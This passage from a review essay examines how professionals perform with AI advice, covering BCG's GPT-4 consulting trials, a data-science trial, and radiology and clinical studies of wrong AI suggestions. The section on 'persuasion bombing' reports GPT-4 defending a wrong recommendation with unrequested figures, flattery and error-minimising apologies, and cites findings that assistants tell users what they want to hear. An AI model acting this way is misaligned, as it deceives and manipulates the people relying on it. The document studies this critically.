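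Candelon and colleagues exaggerate in the other direction when they write that even participants who had been warned "did not challenge" GPT-4's output. Of the consultants given both the training and the warning, 60% chose the right brand, so some of them must have rejected GPT-4's first answer, pushed it towards a better one or made the choice themselves.

If the training did make people less accurate, it may have done so by making them more confident in their ability to use GPT-4. BCG's authors suggest this but offer no measurements of confidence. The practice session could have had a similar effect, since people who tried GPT-4 on a case they had just solved and got a fluent answer may have given that experience more weight than the warning.

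For the working paper, the researchers also measured how closely each answer on the shoe tasks matched the most similar text GPT-4 had written, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The most common average was about 0.87, so many people changed only a few words. Trained consultants kept even more of GPT-4's text than untrained ones. They may have written better prompts and got drafts that needed less editing, or they may have trusted GPT-4 more; the researchers could not tell which. On these tasks, people who kept more of the text got higher scores, and the trained group did slightly better than the untrained one. On a case where GPT-4's draft recommended the wrong brand, keeping most of the text would lead to a wrong answer.

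The timing also fits this account. On the Kleding case, trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than untrained ones, and more than six minutes sooner after adjusting for their speed on the baseline task. On the shoe tasks they were, if anything, slower. Skitka's training, which reduced the number of false instructions that students followed, taught only about the errors people make with automated aids. BCG's training combined a warning about GPT-4 with lessons in how to get more out of it, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

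### How far one case can support the general claim

The claim that professionals do worse outside the jagged frontier rests here on a single task, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation. With 373 participants, the estimate for the Kleding case is fairly reliable, but it provides little evidence of how often such cases turn up in a consultant's week, or whether the drop would be as large on another task that GPT-4 gets wrong. The result also applies only to GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023.

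The consultants also did not have to work out where GPT-4's competence ended. Each worked on either the shoe case or the Kleding case, so no one moved from a task that suited GPT-4 to one that did not and had the chance to notice the difference. The Kleding task came closest to offering that chance, because GPT-4 was good at writing the memo but bad at choosing the brand. The researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex, but the published results do not include participants' ratings of how hard the tasks seemed. The idea that tasks inside and outside GPT-4's competence look alike to the people doing them is therefore an assumption of the experiment.

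The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan beforehand so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. The plan covered the groups, the outcomes and the main analyses, but it did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. These omissions barely weaken the finding that accuracy fell, because the researchers always intended to compare the groups. The frontier is an interpretation they added, and it needs support from other tasks.

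The participants were also volunteers early in their careers, and the researchers note that more senior people might respond differently. A partner who has seen many companies like Kleding might be quicker to distrust a tidy spreadsheet. But the earlier results on mammograms and skin cancer give little reason to assume that experience protects people from wrong advice.

Stephen Downes, commenting on a follow-up study of the consultants, was not sure that the case had a right answer. He wrote that as a business student he might defend his own answer against a professor's expert judgment. Real investment decisions are less clear-cut than the grading. But 84% of the unaided consultants chose the same brand out of three, while only about a third would have chosen it by guessing. At the least, GPT-4 moved people away from a conclusion that most of their colleagues reached independently.

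Many of the consultants lost a right answer they would have had without GPT-4, but whether they trusted it too much depends partly on how often it solved the case alone (a). The published results do not include that score. The working paper reports 100 ChatGPT sessions without a human, but the researchers used them only to measure how varied its shoe ideas were. A similar run on the Kleding case would have measured a, so it would not have to be assumed to be zero.

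Candelon and colleagues see a paradox in the two sets of results, in which people mistrust GPT-4 where it is strong and trust it too much where it is weak. On the shoe tasks, people who changed GPT-4's draft more tended to score lower. But different people did the two sets of tasks, and a single habit could produce both results. Someone who always edits GPT-4's draft moderately will look too sceptical when the draft is excellent and too trusting when it is wrong.

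The experiment provides the least evidence on whether the consultants noticed that GPT-4 was failing. The published results do not include how confident people were in their recommendations. The closest evidence comes from informal conversations afterwards, in which many participants told BCG they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. That suggests that at least some of them did not suspect a problem, but BCG does not say how many participants said this or how many of them had picked the wrong brand.

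## What the consultants did with GPT-4, and a second trial that came out differently

The results of the Kleding experiment show how often GPT-4 led consultants to the wrong brand, and the chat logs give some idea of how. BCG's platform recorded every exchange with a time stamp, and the researchers interviewed participants afterwards. Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School was the first author of two studies of this material, and most of his co-authors had also worked on the original experiment.

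### Three ways of working with GPT-4

The first study covered all 244 consultants who had GPT-4. The researchers sorted them by whether the person or the AI decided what needed doing, and which of the two decided how to do it.

The largest group, 60% of the consultants, set the direction themselves but left much of the execution to GPT-4. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) call them "cyborgs" and describe them as talking to GPT-4 throughout the task. These consultants split the case into smaller parts, gave GPT-4 a role to play, pointed out contradictions and pushed back on answers they disagreed with.

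Another 14% were "centaurs", who kept control of both decisions and used GPT-4 for a few specific jobs. They asked it for background on the industry, methods and formulas, and help polishing text they had written. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked GPT-4 for the formula for a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then did the calculation in Excel.

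The remaining 27% were "self-automators", who pasted all the data into one or two prompts. Of these, 44% submitted GPT-4's memo unchanged, which is about 29 people, or one in eight of the consultants with GPT-4. The rest made only superficial edits. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that such behaviour may be more common in ordinary work, because these consultants were unusually diligent and knew researchers were studying them.

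Graders found the self-automators' memos less persuasive than those of the other two groups, which were about equal. A manager might therefore have suspected that the self-automators had done little work, even though GPT-4 improved the average memo.

### Which style was most accurate

Centaurs picked the right brand most often. Neither the Harvard institute nor Candelon and colleagues give a percentage for each style, but the overall results narrow the range. Of the 244 consultants, roughly 34 were centaurs, and about 159 (65%) picked the right brand. Even if every centaur was right, so were about 60% of the other 210. Since the centaurs did better than average, the share of cyborgs and self-automators who were right must have been between about 60% and 65%.

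How that average splits between the two groups matters a lot. If GPT-4's first answer was always wrong, the self-automators who changed nothing were all wrong too. If all 66 or so self-automators were wrong, then about 89% of the cyborgs and centaurs were right, slightly more than the 84% among consultants without AI, and handing over the whole job would explain all of the harm. But if the self-automators did about as well as the cyborgs, then close engagement with GPT-4 gave people little protection. The ranking of the groups is compatible with both explanations.

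Candelon and colleagues report that cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its confident-sounding justification of a wrong answer.

The ranking also does not show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate, because the consultants chose their own styles. Stronger consultants may have felt less need to hand over the analysis. Some may also have read the interviews and worked out the right brand first, then used GPT-4 only to tidy the memo, which would make them look like centaurs in the logs. If so, the centaurs did well because they had mostly worked like the unaided group and had chosen a brand without GPT-4's influence.

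Training may also have affected people's choices. Candelon and colleagues write that the consultants were not given different instructions about how to work with AI, but 125 of the 244 had taken the half-hour prompting session, and that group was less accurate than the other GPT-4 users. If the session encouraged people to give GPT-4 more of the work, then training explains part of the difference between styles. On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026) adds that the sample is narrow and the categories are not rigid.

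There were only about 34 centaurs, so chance could also have affected their score. If centaurs had an 84% chance of picking the right brand, a group that size could easily score anywhere from 72% to 96%. Randomly assigning consultants to each working style would separate the effect of the style from differences between the people who choose it.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) found a different ranking. It scored predictions with a scaled Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The nine "cyborgs" scored 3.8, AI models working alone scored 5.5, and 24 "automators" scored 10.4. The automators still did better than people without AI.

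The models were therefore much better than unaided people at this task, whereas GPT-4 was worse than them on the Kleding case. Close collaboration helps more when the assistant is usually right, but when it is usually wrong, people are safer doing the analysis themselves. Nine people are too few to establish that cyborgs do best, even at forecasting. The cyborgs also scored higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, so the style may again have attracted a particular kind of person.

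### What happened when consultants questioned GPT-4

Randazzo's second study looked at consultants who challenged GPT-4's recommendation by checking its facts, pointing out flaws or arguing against its conclusion. Walsh reports a sample of 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The 72 consultants would have needed to write about 60 prompts each, on a task that took GPT-4 users around half an hour. The prompts more likely came from all 244 consultants, at about 18 each. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 as the number of consultants in the study.

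If only the 72 questioned GPT-4 in the chat, then seven in ten of the consultants who had access to it never did. More may have, because pushing back was one of the cyborgs' habits and there were about 146 cyborgs. Consultants could also have checked GPT-4's answer against the interviews without writing anything in the chat.

GPT-4's replies changed as the questioning went on:

1. When a consultant first queried the recommendation, GPT-4 repeated it with more statistics and analysis in support. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data that the consultants had not requested.
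2. When the consultant pressed further, the replies took on a more emotional tone. They contained apologies, compliments and assurances of effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same.
3. When the consultant still objected, GPT-4 drew on a wider range of appeals. Its replies stressed the reliability of its work, restated its reasoning and built rapport, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch.

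The researchers called this pattern "persuasion bombing". They classified the replies using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: ethos (credibility), logos (logic) and pathos (emotion). Appeals to credibility included showing step-by-step calculations and apologizing in ways that made an error sound minor. One reply apologized for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had supplied no financial data. Appeals to logic included comparisons with precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion included telling consultants they were correct and using "we" to describe the work as a partnership.

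An apology or a concession could therefore make it seem that GPT-4 had reconsidered. A consultant who pointed out an error might get back an admission, a new table and the same conclusion. The consultant would have to redo the analysis to find out whether the correction should have changed the recommendation.

### Why a self-check is not an independent check

A check is informative only if its result depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a consultant thinks there is a 50% chance that GPT-4 picked the right brand, and asks it to check. If GPT-4 confirms 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its confirmation should raise the consultant's confidence only to 51%. Confirmation from a colleague who confirms 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones should raise it to 83%.

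A chat model's self-check is probably closer to the first case, because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answer. Its training is also the same, so if it gave the spreadsheet too much weight the first time, it will probably do so again. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, also point out that the replies respond to the reviewer's doubts. The reviewer's judgement then stops being independent of the model too.

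A model that agreed with every objection would be no better as a check. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by the AI company Anthropic that found assistants can favour answers that match a user's views over truthful ones. An assistant that did this would agree with a consultant's mistaken objection.

Good's argument implies that a rational person should not expect a worthless check to leave them worse off, because they would give it almost no weight. But people may treat a longer defence of an answer as new evidence for it. The cyborgs who accepted GPT-4's justification of a wrong answer seem to have done this, and may have ended up more confident than if they had never asked GPT-4 to justify it.

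### Objections to the persuasion study

Downes considers the study dated because it used OpenAI's 2023 model. The logs cannot show how a model from late 2026 responds to a challenge. He also argues that GPT-4 was imitating how people respond when told to "validate" an answer, as its designers built it to do. The word is ambiguous, since a manager who asks an analyst to validate a recommendation may want it tested or may want more evidence for it. Some consultants may have asked for support without meaning to.

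The word "persuasion" also suggests an aim, which chat logs cannot show. Lifshitz goes further in Walsh's article, saying that the logic of systems like GPT-4 is "designed for adoption and stickiness". That is a claim about why OpenAI built GPT-4 as it did, and conversations with consultants cannot establish it. The choice of word matters less in practice, since many supporting figures can sway a reader whether or not the effect is intended.

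A more serious weakness is that the study used only a case that GPT-4 got wrong, where standing firm looks like a fault. If GPT-4 had been right, the same replies might have stopped consultants from abandoning a correct answer. To learn whether GPT-4 defended its answers more strongly when they were correct, researchers would need logs of people challenging it on both kinds of case. The finding that harder questioning brought more intense persuasion might also partly reflect the length of the conversations, since longer ones leave more room for every kind of appeal.

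Downes doubts that the case has a correct answer. If that doubt is justified, it undermines this study more than the original experiment, because GPT-4 would only have been generating arguments for a reasonable opinion. But 84% of the unaided consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* agreed on an answer, which makes it hard to see GPT-4's choice as equally well supported.

In its 2023 account of the experiment, BCG says that people could reach the right answer by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through. Asking for a new analysis of the interviews may work better than asking GPT-4 whether it is sure, but neither account compares the two approaches.

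### A trial with tasks that neither side could do alone

In the Kleding experiment, GPT-4 failed at something most consultants could do by themselves. BCG's next large experiment tested tasks beyond the consultants' own abilities. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, draws this contrast. BCG ran the later experiment with researchers from Boston University and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

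In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned consultants to work with or without ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4. Most reported no coding experience. The ChatGPT group had 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group had 20 minutes on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources that data scientists use.

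Each consultant then got two of three 90-minute tasks, chosen at random: a coding task, a test of statistical understanding and a prediction problem. BCG's data scientists and OpenAI researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could do and explain parts of the work, but a person had to contribute at several steps. On a real project, BCG would have assigned the work to a data scientist. Data scientists also did the tasks without generative AI as a benchmark.

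The size of the trial depends on who counts as a participant. Wiles and colleagues describe a trial of 986 consultants, and their abstract gives 573, but only 487 submitted work. The trial had appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* by November 2026, and *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026) gives the published sample as 487. An earlier BCG report gives 480 consultants and 44 data scientists.

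About half of the 986 participants therefore handed in nothing. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but not necessarily among those who finish. If weaker consultants finished with ChatGPT but gave up without it, the trial would understate how much ChatGPT helped. It could also overstate the help, for example if people who struggled with ChatGPT were the ones who dropped out.

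The consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group on all three tasks. The researchers expressed scores relative to the data scientists' average.

| Task | Gain over control group | ChatGPT users compared with data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 49 percentage points | Those with some coding skill did equally well |
| Statistics | 20 percentage points | Those with some coding skill did equally well |
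| Prediction | 17 percentage points | Well below |

As a group, the consultants using ChatGPT did not match the data scientists. ChatGPT brought them much closer to expert work, but only those who already had some relevant skill reached the benchmark, and only on two tasks. In an earlier report, BCG had answered "an unequivocal yes" to whether generative AI could fill skill gaps, which is too strong. The data scientists might also have scored higher if they had been allowed to use ChatGPT.

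### What the consultants learned

After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used ChatGPT had performed better on the tasks, but Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that they did better than the control group on the questions. The researchers compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that adds strength only while someone has it on.

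The ChatGPT users handed in much better work but showed no measurable advantage in learning over the control group. They may still have learned something, because the control group had spent the same time on similar problems with Stack Overflow and may have learned something too. Neely warns that employers who see a junior analyst produce senior-level work with AI may wrongly conclude that the analyst is developing quickly.

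The result is also a reason to be cautious about the skills that Randazzo and his colleagues attribute to each working style. They concluded that centaurs deepened their business expertise, cyborgs became better at using AI and self-automators gained neither skill. But GPT-4 users spent only about half an hour on the Kleding case on average. Someone who asks for a growth-rate formula may learn it, but only a later test without the assistant would show whether they did.

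The trial by Wiles and colleagues also measured how well people could judge where the assistant would fail, which the Kleding experiment did not. Before the tasks, consultants predicted whether GPT-4 could correctly answer a series of questions. After the experiment, those who had used ChatGPT were worse than the control group at guessing which kinds of problem it could solve, and more overconfident in its abilities.

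The participants may have given ChatGPT credit for work that depended on their own contributions, even though they had just spent up to three hours using it on tasks chosen because it could not do them alone. The result does not show whether they noticed particular mistakes while working. But it is direct evidence that using an assistant, even on tasks outside its competence, can leave people with a less accurate idea of what it can do.

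### Why the two trials came out differently

People did better on the data science tasks with ChatGPT, even though the tasks were outside its competence in the sense that it tended to fail at them when used alone. This contradicts the simple rule that professionals do worse whenever they use an assistant outside its competence. The rule holds only under the circular definition of the frontier, by which these tasks would be inside it because people did better with the AI.

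The switch formula offers a better explanation when applied to each step of a task rather than to the task as a whole. If ChatGPT never solves the whole task alone, a is zero, and the formula allows no gains. But a data science task has many steps, and ChatGPT could do some of them well. In the step-by-step version, a is the share of steps that ChatGPT gets right, and h is the share that the consultant would get right without it.

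The following illustration keeps the earlier values for helpful switches (r = 0.6) and harmful ones (w = 0.25).

| Person's accuracy alone | Change if the assistant is never right | Change if it is right 20% of the time | Change if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 points | +8.8 points | +31.4 points |
| 84% | −21.0 points | −14.9 points | −2.6 points |

Someone who would get 10% of the steps right alone gains a lot from an assistant that gets 60% right, while someone who would get 84% right loses slightly from the same assistant. The two differ only in how many right answers they have to lose. A beginner may be worse at spotting bad advice and so give up right answers more often when the assistant is wrong, which means w could be much higher than 0.25. But even a beginner who gave up a right answer every time the assistant was wrong could lose at most ten points,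 because they would have only 10% right alone.

Wiles and Horton (2024) note that people sometimes accept AI suggestions that are worse than what they would have done themselves. This could do little harm on the data science tasks, because few of the consultants would have done better on their own, but most of them would have on the Kleding case.

The step-by-step view also fits the Kleding memos. A consultant could have let GPT-4 help with the writing and ignored its advice on the brand, as some of the centaurs apparently did.

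Low unaided skill may not be the whole explanation, because the trials differed in other ways. The Kleding case contained a deliberately hidden trap that made a wrong answer look complete. Faulty code often produces an error message or an obviously strange result, so even a beginner can tell that something is wrong. The data science tasks also required a person to step in several times, while a self-automator could get a finished Kleding memo from one prompt.

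The formula predicts that consultants who could already code would gain less from ChatGPT than those who could not, provided both groups handled its advice the same way. The consultants who could code matched the data scientists on two tasks while using ChatGPT, but this does not settle the question because it does not show how much ChatGPT improved their performance. A fuller test would give beginners and experts the same tasks and the same assistant, with an unaided control group for each.

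## Radiologists and other doctors given wrong AI advice, 2023 to 2026

In radiology, researchers can run something close to the test that the consulting trials lacked. They can show beginners and experts the same images, with and without an AI's advice, and control whether the advice is right.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The rating guides the patient's follow-up care. Each image came with a suggested rating from a purported AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

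When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% of the time, and the most experienced 46% of the time.

It is tempting to read the fall from 80% to 20% as a loss of 60 percentage points and to set it beside the 19 points that the BCG consultants lost. But BCG compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had no AI. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, and their figures include no ratings made without any. In the terms of the switch formula, a person's accuracy is h + (1 − h)r with right advice and h(1 − w) with wrong advice, which gives:

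gap between right and wrong advice = (1 − h)r + hw

The gap is therefore the benefit of right advice plus the harm of wrong advice. If the least experienced radiologists would have rated half the images correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 10 points. For the most experienced, wrong advice could have lowered accuracy by anywhere from zero to about 34 points. These figures all assume that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

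The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate an adviser is and sees it get ten out of ten right should put the chance that the next answer is right at about 92% (11/12, by a standard rule of probability). Only 70% of the remaining suggestions were correct. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

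### An accurate AI that brought no average gain

Agarwal and colleagues collected readings both with and without AI, and did not insert errors into the AI's advice. Their 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely, judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, they rated the likelihood of various conditions on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they had only the X-ray, and at other times they also had the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each condition, or both.

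Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The radiologists knew much more about their assistant than the consultants knew about GPT-4. Before they started, they saw figures on its performance and 50 example X-rays with its output. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the one who had it 85% of the time, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A decision-maker who optimally combined the AI's estimate with a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

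Yet the radiologists did no better on average with the AI than without it, even though seeing its output narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

The average changed little because gains and losses offset each other. The AI's estimates improved radiologists' assessments when they gave a condition a low probability, and worsened them when they fell in the middle of the range. The estimates also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

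To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own opinion:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if not. Someone who combines this evidence correctly with their own judgment gives a weight of 1 to both the evidence (b) and the judgment (d). The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight, an error called automation neglect. For example, a radiologist who thinks a condition is as likely as not should become 90% sure after AI evidence with a strength of nine, but with a b of 0.26 becomes only 64% sure.

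The harm came from a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as if it came from a separate source, even though they and the AI looked at the same X-ray and so their opinions overlapped. Automation neglect, which means giving the AI's estimate too little weight, cannot explain the harm, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction and ends up better off than without it.

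This mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance at 50% for one of them, and the AI says 30%. Suppose the AI usually says about 60% for X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist. Its 30% is then evidence against disease, and the radiologist should go below 50%. But a radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's reading and their own will compare 30% with the 10% rate among all patients, take it as further evidence of disease, and go up to about 59%. On average, the real radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

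The researchers sorted the assessments by what a person would conclude from the AI's estimate if they ignored the overlap. The table shows the change in the distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Conclusion of someone who ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it should be | 25% | −9.5 points |
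| Right direction, but too strong | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, because a large benefit on a quarter of the assessments offset small losses on the rest.

The researchers had not planned to use this model, and chose it from a short list because it fitted best. The conclusion that radiologists lost accuracy when the AI's prediction was uncertain comes from the experimental comparison and does not depend on this model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports evidence of automation neglect in its experiment, where participants kept their first assessments although the AI was often more accurate.

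### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's estimate to calculate whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's output. They put the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more, up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate. The AI alone did better than radiologists with its help when its estimate strongly indicated that a condition was absent, but radiologists did better without it when its estimate was uncertain. The most accurate division of cases also saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time compared with having them read every case.

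This result depends on the radiologists' mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the best arrangement would be for them to work with the AI on 79% of cases.

The scheme uses the AI's own uncertainty to identify cases outside its competence. The consultants had no such signal, because GPT-4 gave them a fluent recommendation without a probability. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their advice to work "next to as opposed to with" AI applies to generative AI.

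There are practical obstacles in radiology as well. The calculation covers one condition at a time, but someone still has to check the X-ray for all the others after the AI rules one out. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI may also read them differently. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles. Rajpurkar described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

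AI already works alone on some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 diabetic patients in which a system operating without a specialist detected 87% of those with eye disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

### Whether experience protects radiologists

Evidence is mixed on whether hospitals could rely on senior radiologists to catch an AI's errors. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. A much larger analysis by Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, gives less support to relying on seniority. It studied 140 of the participants in the Stanford X-ray experiment across 15 conditions. Some radiologists clearly gained from the AI and others lost, but years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not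 predict which, whether the researchers used them separately or together.

Skill didn't predict how much readers gained either. Yu and colleagues found a slight tendency for weaker readers to gain more, as the switch formula suggests they should, but it was not statistically significant.

Yu and colleagues also showed how easily researchers can produce such a pattern by accident. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some unaided cases will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without AI, so the AI will seem to have helped. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, weaker radiologists appeared to gain about a third of a point for every extra point of unaided error, a highly significant result. When they used separate cases, the result was no longer significant. This adds to the doubt about the older finding from the British mammography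 trial that software harmed the most able readers, since that analysis also used the same readings twice.

The size of the AI's error mattered more than which radiologist was reading. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the right answer, radiologists' own error fell by 0.7 points compared with their unaided readings. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, radiologists' error rose by about 17 points. This is direct evidence that wrong advice does harm, but such extreme errors were rare, accounting for 371 assessments compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate group. AI estimates that were too high also did more damage than estimates that were too low by the same amount.

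Two smaller studies from 2025 examined false and good advice separately and compared people with different levels of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm.

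| Readers (three in each group) | Sure there was no aneurysm where the AI raised a false alarm, without → with AI | Share of real aneurysms found, without → with AI | Specificity, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

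The AI made trainees doubt normal vessels. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of its 30 false alarms, compared with nine without the AI. It also helped them find every real aneurysm. The neuroradiologists hardly changed in either respect. Each group had three people, and only the trainees' changes in aneurysm ratings, follow-up recommendations and detection were statistically significant.

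Radiologists who recommended follow-up did not necessarily believe the AI's finding. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. The study also tested only false alarms. Many readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Misses of this kind had hurt the performance of readers when the AI left mammograms unmarked.

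Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. Forty qualified radiographers and 54 students each looked at about three examinations of arms and hands. They first judged these without the AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, and finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The researchers deliberately used a poor AI, which was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

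When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and radiographers' fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13 to 15 percentage points in both groups. Students said the AI's verdict had changed their minds in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for radiographers. However, the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

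Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, although nobody told the participants which answers were right. They seem to have sensed that the AI was unreliable, but they still gave up some right answers because of its advice.

These results are consistent with those of Yu and colleagues, who measured the net effect across all cases. An experienced reader may resist more false alarms but also have fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. The aneurysm study shows this, since the trainees had both the largest benefit and the largest harm. Their average change could therefore match that of the neuroradiologists even though the AI influenced the trainees far more. Experience probably reduces harmful switches, but the evidence comes from small groups, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still gave the wrong rating on more than half of the images with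 wrong suggestions.

### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

Doctors outside radiology often have to combine a patient's history, examination and test results. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians written cases with three possible diagnoses. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians' baseline accuracy without AI was 73.0%. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a model with a deliberate, systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points.

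This fall can be compared with the consultants' 19-point fall because both are measured against people working unaided. If the biased advice was always wrong, clinicians lost about 15% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, close to the estimated 16% for consultants who had GPT-4 without the prompting overview. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy to well below the unaided level.

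Chat models were a new kind of adviser that could discuss a whole case. To test whether they helped, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to work with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little or nothing from using a model that did much better on these cases by itself.

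Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his collaborators then tested what happened when such advice was wrong. Their trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what chat models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

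Doctors given flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations did not contain the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The preferred diagnosis of doctors given the flawed recommendations was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

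The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the difference, as in Dratsch's experiment, includes the benefit that the other group got from sound recommendations. The unaided score from the trial by Goh and colleagues cannot serve as a baseline, because the doctors, cases and scoring were different. But an average over six cases understates the effect of each error. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. Some doctors may have spotted an error and then distrusted good recommendations too, in which case the harm was spread more evenly across the cases.

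The trial shows that wrong AI advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed this with a larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw cues about how reliable the advice was. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, so the others had lost accuracy they could have kept. But no group received error-free advice or worked without AI, so the trial cannot show how much harm the errors did in total. The newer model did not make the doctors' task easier, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

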